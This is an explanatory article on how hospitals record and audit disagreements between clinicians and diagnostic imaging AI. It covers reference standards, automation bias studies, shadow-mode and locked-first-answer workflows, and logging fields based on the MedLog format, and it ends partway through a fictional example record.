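# Recording and auditing disagreements between clinicians and diagnostic AI

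## What disagreement between clinician and AI can and cannot show

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a medical image, a tissue slide or a patient's record and returns a conclusion about disease, usually that some finding is present or absent. Ordinarily, a clinician examines the same case and considers the software's conclusion when making the diagnosis. Most such products are for radiology. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* cites census figures from the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), the profession's UK body, showing that three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI and 58% use it to help identify features on scans. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* reports that chest X-ray tools already run in half of England's NHS trusts, the organisations that manage its public hospitals, and that ministers want them in every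 trust by 2029. NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and technologies, is more cautious. It recommends that centres already using these tools on X-rays from primary care may continue only under an evaluation framework and alongside a clinician's review.

In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from primary care patients at five English trusts in a trial of the diagnostic software qXR. As soon as the radiographer had taken an X-ray, qXR checked it for 29 kinds of abnormality and sent a marked-up copy to the hospital's image archive. A radiologist, or a radiographer trained to report, then read the X-ray with those marks available and wrote the official report. The trial's main purpose was to test whether moving flagged X-rays to the front of the queue would speed up lung cancer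 diagnosis, and it did not. The investigators also compared the AI's findings with the report for every X-ray, and the two differed on 28,261 of them (30.3%).

A hospital's paired record stores the AI's and the clinician's conclusions for each case, with the times and software versions needed to interpret them. A disagreement is a case on which the two reach different conclusions about the same finding, whoever is right. Because either may be wrong, a list of disagreements shows which cases to review, not which mistakes the AI made. The list also omits cases on which both reached the same wrong conclusion.

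### Measuring accuracy

Nobody can call the AI or the clinician wrong without a reference standard, the best available evidence of the truth about the case. For a shadow on the lung that might be a biopsy, a later CT scan, or what happened to the patient over the following year. Where none of these exists, a panel of experts may have to do. Set against the reference standard, every AI conclusion is a true positive (the AI flagged a finding that is there), a false positive (it flagged one that is not), a true negative (it rightly passed the case) or a false negative (it passed a case that has the finding). Three measures follow:

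- Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of cases with the finding that the AI calls positive.
- Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives), the share of cases without the finding that the AI calls negative.
- Positive predictive value = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of the AI's positive calls that are correct.

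A tool's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients it is used on. Advanced disease is easier to see than early disease, so a tool tends to do better where patients arrive late in their illness. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the finding is. Where the finding is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even for a good tool, and the same arithmetic applies to clinicians. A vendor's validation figures therefore cannot establish how the tool performs in a particular hospital.

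Local figures are only as reliable as the reference standard used to calculate them. The RCR's guidance for departments already using AI, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), gives pathology or the patient's final outcome as the ideal and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as a substitute. The report is the easiest substitute to obtain, but using it as the reference makes the radiologist right by definition, and the AI's "sensitivity" is then just the share of the radiologist's positives that the AI matched.

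The guidance's own example has this problem. In its model audit for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), auditors compare the AI's findings with the reports, and experts re-examine the discrepancies. A case counts as a "true negative" if the AI and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax, so a pneumothorax that both missed counts as a correct answer and inflates the AI's sensitivity and specificity. A note to the protocol recommends manual review to establish the truth before calculating these measures. That would fix the problem if the review included cases where the AI and the report agree, but the steps as written send only the discrepancies to the experts.

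Research has a similar gap. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of dental AI, points out that under the main reporting guidelines, researchers should describe their reference standard but need not say whether it was independent of the test. A second reading of the same X-ray meets these guidelines. The review mentions a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology, meaning it detected about a quarter of the disease confirmed by tissue examination.

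### The four combinations

An audit of paired records starts with two conclusions per case, the clinician's and the AI's, and no reference standard. These conclusions make a two-by-two table that is easy to confuse with the table of true and false positives, which has the same shape.

| | Clinician: finding present | Clinician: finding absent |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: finding present** | Agreed positive. May contain false alarms that both raised, or two different findings under one label. | Disagreement. Either the AI raised a false alarm or the clinician missed the finding. |
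| **AI: finding absent** | Disagreement. Either the AI missed the finding or the clinician raised a false alarm. | Agreed negative. May contain findings that both missed. |

When the AI and the clinician have answered the same yes-or-no question, a disagreement proves that one of them is wrong, but it does not show which. In some published studies the clinicians were right more often, and in others the AI was. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a 2025 study of children with brittle bones, a majority of the radiologists contradicted the AI 86 times and were right 76 times. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a 2025 study from Singapore, the AI was right in 174 of 319 disagreements with consultants and in 560 of 838 with junior residents, mostly over cancers that the human reader had missed. The results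 differ partly because the fracture study counted only cases where at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and a single radiologist on a night shift has no such majority for support. Still, a department that assumed either the clinician or the AI was usually right would be badly wrong in some settings.

A difference between the clinician's record and the AI's output is a real disagreement only if both were answering the same question. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a 2026 study, the AI's output and the radiology report differed on the presence, number, size or location of nodules in 546 of 650 scans. The adjudicator, an expert who decided the correct conclusion in those cases, sided with the original report in all but two. In 206 of the scans, the discrepancy involved only nodules that called for no action or details that did not affect the nodule category. A radiologist may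 see a tiny harmless nodule and leave it out of the report because it isn't worth recording, so its absence from the report doesn't show that the radiologist and the AI disagree about whether it exists.

Expert review does not always show whether the clinician or the AI was right either. The reviewers in the chest X-ray trial of Woznitza and colleagues examined 26,505 discordant X-rays and judged that 21,511 showed nothing to act on. Doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers in that group. Some of those cancers may have been invisible on the X-ray, which is the problem with treating a second reading of an image as the truth about the patient.

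Agreement on a positive result can be misleading, because the two readers may have flagged different findings. When the same investigators sorted patients with cancer by whether the AI and the report were normal or abnormal, any feature made a reading abnormal, so an X-ray on which the AI marked an enlarged heart and the radiologist a nodule would count as agreement. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, includes a mammogram on which the AI marked a real cancer in the right breast and a false one in the left, and the human reader then dismissed the real one. A record of only "AI positive" for that woman would not distinguish the two marks. Agreement can also come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Shared false alarms tend to be discovered, because the patient goes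 on to have a CT scan or biopsy that comes back clear.

When a clinician and an AI both miss a finding, their agreement gives no one a reason to order another test, and the case looks like a correct negative. The 2026 study *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 brain scans that two radiologists and three AI products had checked for bleeding. All five called 3,517 of the scans negative, and only the other 385 went to adjudication. Among those 385, the AI products found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. Adding readers can therefore reveal some shared errors, but a bleed that all five missed would still be counted among the 3,517 negatives.

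Information from outside the two readings can reveal errors that the clinician and the AI share. Woznitza and colleagues had the patients' later cancer diagnoses, so they could count 33 lung cancers, out of 558, where the AI reading and the report were both normal. A review of disagreements alone would have found none of these 33. Those patients waited a median of 177 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days where both readings were abnormal.

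An AI will look much better than it is if a hospital tests it only on the cancers its clinicians found. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) treated the 70% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores as negative. At that setting, the AI missed only 1.8% of the cancers that screening had detected but 34.5% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, although not all of these were visible at the time of screening. Clinicians and AI may also miss the same types of lesion. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), masses were the type that both missed most often, at about 41% of the cancers each had missed, although human readers missed relatively more calcifications.

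The AI and the clinician can each call a case positive or negative, which gives four cells. Each cell can be split into cases with the finding and cases without it, making eight groups. Adjudicating every disagreement separates four of these groups but leaves the agreed cases unsorted. This is enough to establish whether the AI or the clinician was right more often, because on an agreed case they are either both right or both wrong. To calculate the AI's positive predictive value, an auditor needs the truth about every case it flagged, including the agreed positives. The RCR's simplest audit collects this by reviewing all AI-positive X-rays. Neither method can measure sensitivity, which requires a count of the cases the AI missed. Some of those are among the agreed negatives, which is why figures based on rechecking only the disagreements are biased.

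### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

The Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes three activities that hospitals often run together. Evaluation is the assessment of a tool before or at the point of deployment, to confirm that it performs as expected. Auditing is a structured, periodic review of its outputs against reference standards, to verify that it is still accurate. Monitoring is the continuous or routine observation of operational and safety indicators, to detect change. (The guidance also uses "post-deployment monitoring" as its name for the whole business after installation, audits included, so the narrow sense needs some care.)

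Paired records serve all three purposes, but some require more certainty than others about the correct diagnosis. A department can chart its disagreement rate every week without knowing who was right in any case. Under the guidance, full adjudication may be unnecessary when the aim is to spot a change, provided the method stays the same. A rise in the rate is a reason to investigate. It could come from the AI, a new scanner, a different mix of patients or the radiologists themselves, and it takes an audit to find out which. A steady rate is only weak evidence that performance is holding up, because the AI and the clinicians could both be getting worse on the same cases.

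### What hospitals do at present

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) gives the closest look at everyday practice. It reports interviews with 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, held between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation. Much of what the group described was therefore evaluation in the RCR's sense, which they offered as a guess at how monitoring might later work.

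Radiologists usually compared the AI's results with the radiology reports by hand, going back over past cases. They favoured this method because it is relatively simple. The reports already exist, and the comparison needs no statistics or new software, but it is slow. One American radiologist used language-processing software to extract diagnoses from the reports and list discordant cases for people to check, but others doubted that such software was accurate enough. Some departments had tried an on-screen button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. One interviewee objected that "some will click, some won't click", and that people tend to click on the errors and skip the normal cases. Lack of time was the most common complaint, and one radiologist had done the work unpaid.

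The study had only sixteen participants, whom the researchers chose for their experience of AI or interest in it, so ordinary departments may well have been doing less. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Later evidence suggests slow progress. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of the 66 trusts in England's national programme had a tool in use by November 2024, and that missing data, poor linkage between records and a shortage of staff time limited what trusts could evaluate. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, from September 2026, still describes monitoring as often manual, reactive and ad hoc.

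Among US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 79% monitored it after implementation, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), while *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* puts the share at 58.1%. The figures may differ because of how monitoring was counted, since ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that fewer hospitals monitored all or most of their models than monitored any. These models mostly predict risks from health records. For imaging AI, the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) found little comprehensive piloting or monitoring among the hospitals that used it in 2022, about a quarter of US hospitals.

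A hospital that wants to do better has to make several decisions, and the early ones constrain the rest. It first has to decide whether clinicians record their conclusions before or after they see the AI's result, because that determines how much their agreement can show. It then has to decide what to store for each case and how clinicians should record their reasons for differing from the AI. Next, someone has to select cases for review, including some where the clinician and the AI agreed, and experts have to decide which conclusion was right. The hospital can use those verdicts to estimate error rates and look for the kinds of case on which the AI fails, and it can monitor the disagreement rate between audits. AI that writes free text or reads without a clinician needs separate arrangements, since there may be no second conclusion to compare. Someone also needs the authority to retrain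 staff, change a threshold or switch the tool off when an audit finds a fault.

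## Whether the clinician decides before or after seeing the AI result

A paired record of the clinician's and the AI's conclusions is good evidence about the AI only if neither conclusion influenced the other. Suppose the AI labels a scan normal and the radiologist, having seen that result, agrees. The record is the same whether the radiologist examined the scan carefully and found nothing or looked less carefully because the AI had found nothing.

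An experiment published in July 2026 gives some idea of how many errors this can hide. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. If a hospital's readers behaved the same way, about 71 of every 100 cancers the AI missed would appear as disagreements in records of unaided reading, and about 39 in records of aided reading. The aided records would therefore show about 32 more of these cancers as agreed negatives.

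But readers contradicted the AI's false alarms more often when they could see them. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. An audit of the aided readings would therefore have found fewer of the AI's misses and more of its false alarms than an audit of the unaided ones, even though the AI was the same. The experiment was small, every reader did the unaided round first, and two-thirds of the test cases were cancers, so the exact figures won't transfer to a screening clinic.

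Keeping the two readings apart does not prevent shared misses, because a faint cancer is faint for both readers.

The clinician's opinion can also influence the AI's. An image-reading tool normally receives only the scan, but a language model may receive clinical notes that contain the clinician's opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), a study of 70 US physicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed a customised GPT-4 to analyse each written case before considering the physician's answers. When the prompt already contained the physician's three diagnoses, the model's supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A hospital using such a model needs to store the output from a run without the clinician's draft.

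### Four arrangements

In shadow mode, the AI runs on real cases while its results stay hidden from the clinicians. The records show how often the AI and an unaided clinician differ. Clinicians work as before, so reading takes no longer, but someone has to compare the results afterwards, and the hospital waits longer for any benefit from the tool. Shadow mode cannot show how clinicians will respond to the AI's results, because they never see them.

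The ethical objection to shadow mode is that the AI will sometimes correctly flag something the radiologist missed, such as a clot, and the hospital will hold a warning that nobody reads. Before launch, the hospital can fairly reply that the patient gets the same care as if it had never bought the tool, and that nobody yet knows whether the tool's warnings are worth acting on. This reply weakens as evidence for the tool builds up, and it is weakest for a hospital that switches off a working tool to study it. One compromise is to have a second clinician look at the AI's result after the first has signed the report, and promptly check any urgent finding that only the AI reported. The first clinician's reading and the AI's result remain independent, but the hospital has to pay for the extra checks.

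In a second arrangement, the clinician answers first. The software locks that answer and then reveals the AI's result, and the clinician writes a final report that may differ from the first answer. Each case then has three conclusions instead of two, so an auditor can see where the unaided clinician and the AI differed and how the clinician's answer changed afterward. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends an unaided first read, with the reader's impression recorded, as part of a safer workflow.

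Answering before seeing the AI's result adds some time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first averaged 688 seconds a case, against 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap could have been chance, but it widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. These were long written cases. For an X-ray that takes half a minute to read, most of the added time would probably come from entering an answer.

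Answering before seeing the AI result may also make clinicians' decisions worse. Overall scores in the trial were similar, at 82% for physicians who answered first and 85% for those who saw the AI first, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. If that advantage held up in practice, it would be a reason not to make everyone answer first on every case. The first answer is also not quite the same as an unaided reading, because a radiologist who knows that the AI's result is coming may take less care over the first look.

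When the AI's result is on screen during the reading, the records measure how often clinicians override it. The aided report is the right thing to examine if the hospital wants to judge the diagnoses its patients actually receive, but it is a poor guide to the AI's own errors. The effect on reading time is usually small. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms in which reading took 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 seconds with it, a difference that was not significant. Many marks do slow readers down, however. In the July 2026 experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. The main ethical worry is that a patient whose disease the AI misses may be worse off than with an unaided reader.

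A clinic can also use the AI only to order the worklist, with flagged scans first. Even if the software hides the result itself, a radiologist can guess that the scans at the top of the list were flagged. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list with an unusually high share of cancers can also shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. Agreement between the radiologist and the AI on flagged scans is therefore not fully independent. Reordering adds no reading time, but flagged patients wait less and the rest wait longer, including those whose disease the AI missed. The records can at least show how long the patients with missed disease waited.

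### Experiments on automation bias

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested category for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

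These figures show how much a trusted suggestion can sway a reader, but they don't predict error rates in a clinic, where a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust within weeks.

Experience sometimes gives better protection against AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a 2025 experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. Part of the difference from Dratsch's result may be because a mark on a particular vessel gives an expert something definite to check, while a suggested category does not.

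Training doctors to use AI does not seem to be enough to stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, involved 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to criticise a model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for one group, which scored 73.3%. The other group, whose recommendations were unaltered, scored 84.9%.

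Clinicians don't always follow the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a human. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement from five radiology societies, also describes algorithmic aversion, the opposite of the tendency to follow AI, as the rejection of information that comes from an algorithm.

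Published rates of automation bias can look reassuringly low because of the denominator. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial with pathologists, accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Both percentages are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone.

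An experiment in which clinicians answer first allows a more useful calculation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see the answer of a language model that cited its sources, and then keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The researchers then calculated two rates:

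- Adoption of correct advice: among decisions where the physician was wrong and the AI right, the share that the physician changed to the AI's answer. This was 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
- Resistance to wrong advice: among decisions where the physician was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the physician kept the right answer. This was 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

Physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Those 17 are only 2.3% of all 736 decisions, so a rate based on all decisions would have made the problem look harmless. Physicians were much more likely to keep their right answer when they thought no citation supported the AI's wrong one (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought one did (8 of 23).

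### The pulmonary embolism study

Experiments like these cover a few sessions of work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the radiologists of a US academic health system for up to five years after it began using AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The study covers 117,063 CT scans ordered for suspected embolism between 2012 and 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. The eight sites adopted the AI at different dates between August 2019 and July 2022. Many of the scans predate adoption, and 53,880 have both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis. The vendor supplied the AI's yes-or-no answers, and language-processing software extracted the diagnoses from the reports.

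When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the reading queue and displayed an orange alert, with a preview image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Other scans kept their place and had a grey marker. The tool was meant to prioritise the worklist, but for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. Some radiologists may have formed an opinion before the alert, but nobody recorded it. The data contain only the signed report, so they measure how often radiologists overrode the AI, not how often they would have disagreed with it unaided.

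On average, radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% of the time when it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily. The gap could also arise without any such preference, because clots are uncommon. Suppose 10% of scans show a clot, and two readers who never communicate each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. If their errors are unrelated, the second reader will agree with about 75% of the first reader's positive results and 97% of the negative ones.

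Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed a clot on 2–3% of AI-negative scans throughout.

Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive results. The 95th-percentile rejection rate was around 65% at the start, fell to 30% by the second year and was back at about 50% by the fifth. The median fell from around 20% to zero. Some of this spread must be chance, because many radiologists read few of these scans. The 44 with the lowest volumes read 300 between them, or about seven each, and the AI flagged only roughly one scan in ten, so their individual rejection rates mean very little. Women rejected 11.6% of AI-positive scans and men 18.0%, a barely significant difference statistically. Years of experience and time of day made no clear difference.

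The vendor's system also recorded whether the radiologist moved the pointer over an alert before signing the report. The researchers divided radiologists into four groups by how often they did this:

| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with AI-positive scans |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who seldom hovered were bypassing the AI and relying on their own judgment, while those who hovered most were examining its evidence and finding reasons to reject it. That is plausible, but a pointer's position is weak evidence of what someone was thinking. A radiologist might also hover more often because the flags on that day's scans looked wrong.

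Follow-up scans show a little of what happened after a disagreement. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The percentages and test statistics in the paper imply that the radiologist had rejected an AI alert in only 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 65% of the 26 and both found one in 31%. In another 48 patients, the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected. On the second scan, both found no clot in 54% of the 48, and the same disagreement recurred in 31%.

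The radiologist was not necessarily wrong in that 54%. Clots can dissolve with treatment and new ones can form, so a scan some weeks later is a weak reference standard for the first. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot, they both found one again in only 36% of the patients who came back.

### Learning or automation bias

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI's alerts were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. They add that fear of liability for a missed clot could also lead radiologists to reject fewer alerts, whether or not the alerts were reliable.

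Which explanation is more worrying depends on the AI's positive predictive value at these hospitals, which the study does not have. If 88 of every 100 alerts are for patients with a clot, then radiologists who rejected 30 in the first year dismissed at least 18 real clots, and the fall to 12 rejections may have been a great improvement. If only 70 are, the first-year rejection rate could have been exactly right, and radiologists who accept 88 alerts are diagnosing at least 18 clots that don't exist. That error matters too, because blood-thinning drugs carry a risk of bleeding.

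The rest of the data are mixed. The steady 2–3% rate on AI-negative scans is evidence against radiologists having come to rely on the AI in general, since they should then also have found fewer of the clots it missed. But that rate is an average, and the median radiologist's rate fell sharply. The later rebound among those who disagreed most could mean that some radiologists noticed they had been too trusting, as the researchers suggest, or it could be noise from small caseloads. The AI's interface also changed during the study, and sites and staff joined and left, so part of the fall may be unrelated to trust.

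Expert review of a random sample of AI-positive scans from each year, without access to the AI's result or the original report, would do much to show whether radiologists were learning or deferring to the AI. If they were learning, they should have rejected fewer correct alerts over time while still rejecting the false ones. If they were deferring, they should have rejected fewer of both.

The other is a set of locked first answers from each year. If radiologists' first answers kept differing from the AI on 30% of its alerts while their final reports differed on 12%, the radiologists were changing their minds after seeing the result. With a reference standard, the hospital could calculate the two rates that Chanda and colleagues used, adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice. Adoption would rise under either explanation, but resistance would stay steady if the radiologists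 were learning and fall if automation bias was the cause. If the first answers had moved closer to the AI's, the cause would be a change in the software, the mix of patients or the radiologists' own skill at finding clots.

### Shadow mode first, locked answers afterwards

Most hospitals can sensibly run the AI in shadow mode before launch, then lock clinicians' first answers on a small sample of cases afterwards. The shadow period provides a baseline of independent clinician and AI answers when hiding the AI's results is easiest to defend. After launch, a radiologist who has seen the AI's result still writes the final report for each patient in the locked sample, so the objection to withholding warnings mostly no longer applies. When the vendor supplies a new version, the hospital can run it in shadow mode while clinicians keep using the old one.

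Software should choose the locked cases at random before anyone opens them, and spread them across readers and shifts. If radiologists can choose, they will probably skip busy nights, when they may be most tempted to rely on the AI. The sample also shouldn't consist mainly of scans that the AI has flagged, because readers would soon learn that a request for a first answer probably means the AI has flagged the scan.

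A small sample can detect only large changes. A hospital system that reads 1,400 scans a month for suspected embolism, about the volume in the US study, would collect 840 locked answers a year from a 5% sample. The AI would flag about 90 of those scans. If radiologists' first answers differed from the AI on 15% of the 90, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. A sample that size could reveal a drop on the scale of 30% to 12%, but not one from 15% to 12%.

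Resistance to wrong advice is even harder to measure on live cases, because the only relevant cases are the few in which the AI is wrong and the clinician's first answer is right. Hospitals can't plant errors in real patients' results to get more of these cases, but they can plant errors in training exercises. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that staff ideally practise overriding incorrect AI results in an offline environment, away from patients, and a department could score those sessions. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so a good score would be only mildly reassuring, but a bad one would justify a closer look at the live cases.

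## What to record for each case

An auditor can use a clinician's locked first answer only if the hospital keeps it with the AI's result for the same case and the software version and settings that produced that result. Hospitals have no common format for such a record. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose one called MedLog. They modelled it on syslog, the protocol networked computers use to send event messages to a central log, and tried it in hospitals in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. The trials produced about 3.1 million records, but 93% were predictions of whether patients would miss appointments, and none of the four AI tools read scans. MedLog is a good starting point for recording radiologists' answers alongside the AI's, but it needs additions.

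### The nine MedLog fields

MedLog creates one record each time an AI model runs. Each record has nine fields:

- Header: the record's identifier, the time the model ran, the server and the version of the MedLog format. An optional second identifier links several runs on the same case.
- Model: the AI's name and version, with a reference to the documents that describe its training and known limitations.
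- User: the person or program that started the model. In radiology this is usually the program that forwards scans, so an auditor also needs to know who read the case.
- Target: the patient or examination that the result concerns.
- Inputs: the data the model received. A scan is too large to copy into a log, so the record holds a pointer to the image archive. For a language model, this field holds the prompt, which lets an auditor check whether it contained the clinician's opinion.
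- Artifacts: material the model generated on the way to its answer, such as a heat map, a confidence estimate or a language model's intermediate reasoning. This field is optional.
- Outputs: what the clinician or patient could see, such as a label, a risk score or a paragraph of text.
- Outcomes: what happened afterwards, such as a biopsy result, with a note on how firmly it can be tied to the AI's result.
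- Feedback: users' ratings and comments. A reason code, the short category that says why the clinician and the AI differed, fits here.

This information becomes available at different times, so the software builds each record from a series of messages. When the model starts, the first message creates the record and fills in the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages with the same identifier add the output after a few seconds, the clinician's feedback within the hour, and a biopsy result perhaps weeks later. Because the record exists before the model produces its output, a crash leaves an unfinished record rather than none. Noori and colleagues recommend sending the messages separately from the clinical work, so that a slow log server cannot delay an alert.

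Messages should add to a record and never overwrite it. If a radiologist corrects a report the next day, an auditor needs both the correction and the original.

### Additions for a disagreement audit

MedLog has no separate field for the clinician's conclusion. A hospital could put it under outcomes or feedback, but MedLog treats both as information to add when available, and feedback in particular is often missing. In the Vietnamese trial, which monitored patients with tetanus, clinicians annotated only 1,105 of 3,406 records. Disagreements cannot be audited without the clinician's conclusion, so the record should have a required field for it, along with who reached it and when. If the hospital locks first answers, the record needs separate fields for the first and final conclusions. Each conclusion should refer to a named finding, not just "abnormal".

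The record should also include the AI's raw score and the threshold in force at the time. Many tools calculate a score, often between 0 and 1, and classify a case as positive if the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly might fix a miss that scored 0.49 against a threshold of 0.50, but probably not one that scored 0.02. With the scores, an auditor can work out how many disagreements a different threshold would have produced. Recalculating the scores later may be impossible because the vendor may have withdrawn the old version of the tool.

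Each record should include the scanner model and the versions of its software and any image-processing software, because the AI's version number alone is not enough to explain a change in its results. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software altered the contrast and processing of the images, which tripled the share of women the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. A new threshold, calibrated for the upgraded software, brought the rate back to normal. The AI's version was the same before and after the upgrade, so a record of that version alone would not have shown the change. For AI that reads patient records, the equivalent detail is the test kit used for each laboratory result. Noori and colleagues describe how Clalit Health Services in Israel switched to a new test kit in March 2023, which gradually shifted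 the values of a blood test used by its hospitalisation-risk model.

An auditor also needs to know whether the clinician saw the AI's result before reaching a conclusion. The time the AI finished does not show this. In the pulmonary embolism study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, nearly all alerts reached the typical radiologist after the scan was open. The record therefore needs the times at which the reader opened the case, locked a first answer, saw the AI's result and signed the report. It should also show whether the reader opened any further detail, such as a heat map, although the reader may have opened it without studying it. All the systems involved need synchronised clocks, because a one-minute error could make the AI's result seem to have appeared before the first answer.

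Finally, the record should distinguish a negative result from no result. A database that stores a blank as "negative" will count a failed analysis as agreement whenever the clinician finds nothing, and as an AI miss whenever the clinician finds something. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example in which a child with bleeding in the brain has a CT scan at a hospital whose AI moves urgent scans up the queue. The AI is not approved for children and does not prioritise the scan. The radiographer has noticed the abnormality but assumes the AI will flag it, and the report is hours late. This is a serious workflow failure, but it is not evidence of how well the AI recognises bleeding.

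Four statuses would cover most cases: analysed, failed, excluded as unsuitable, and never sent. MedLog's first message makes it possible to detect failures that occur once the model has started, but a scan that never reached the model produces no message. To find such scans, the hospital has to check its own list of examinations for any with no AI record. A vendor's failure rate cannot replace this check, because the vendor can count only the scans it received.

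### A complete record

The table shows a fictional record for a chest X-ray that the AI checked for pneumothorax. Rows marked with an asterisk are additions to MedLog. All times are on 14 October 2026 unless the table gives another date.

| Part of the record | Entry | Time of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Record 000317; format version 1; server AI-2 | 09:12:40 |
| Model | Product A, version 3.2.1 | 09:12:40 |
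| Threshold* | 0.50 for pneumothorax | 09:12:40 |
| User | Image-forwarding program, version 7 | 09:12:40 |
| Target | Patient P-55210, examination X-84417 | 09:12:40 |
| Inputs | Pointer to one frontal chest X-ray | 09:12:40 |
| Equipment* | Scanner model B, software 5.4; image processing 2.0 | 09:12:40 |
| Processing status* | Analysed | 09:13:05 |
| Artifacts | Pointer to heat map | 09:13:05 |
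| Outputs | Score 0.41; "No pneumothorax" | 09:13:05 |
| Reader* | Radiologist R-118 opened the case | 10:02:10 |
| First conclusion* | Pneumothorax present, top of right lung; locked | 10:03:02 |
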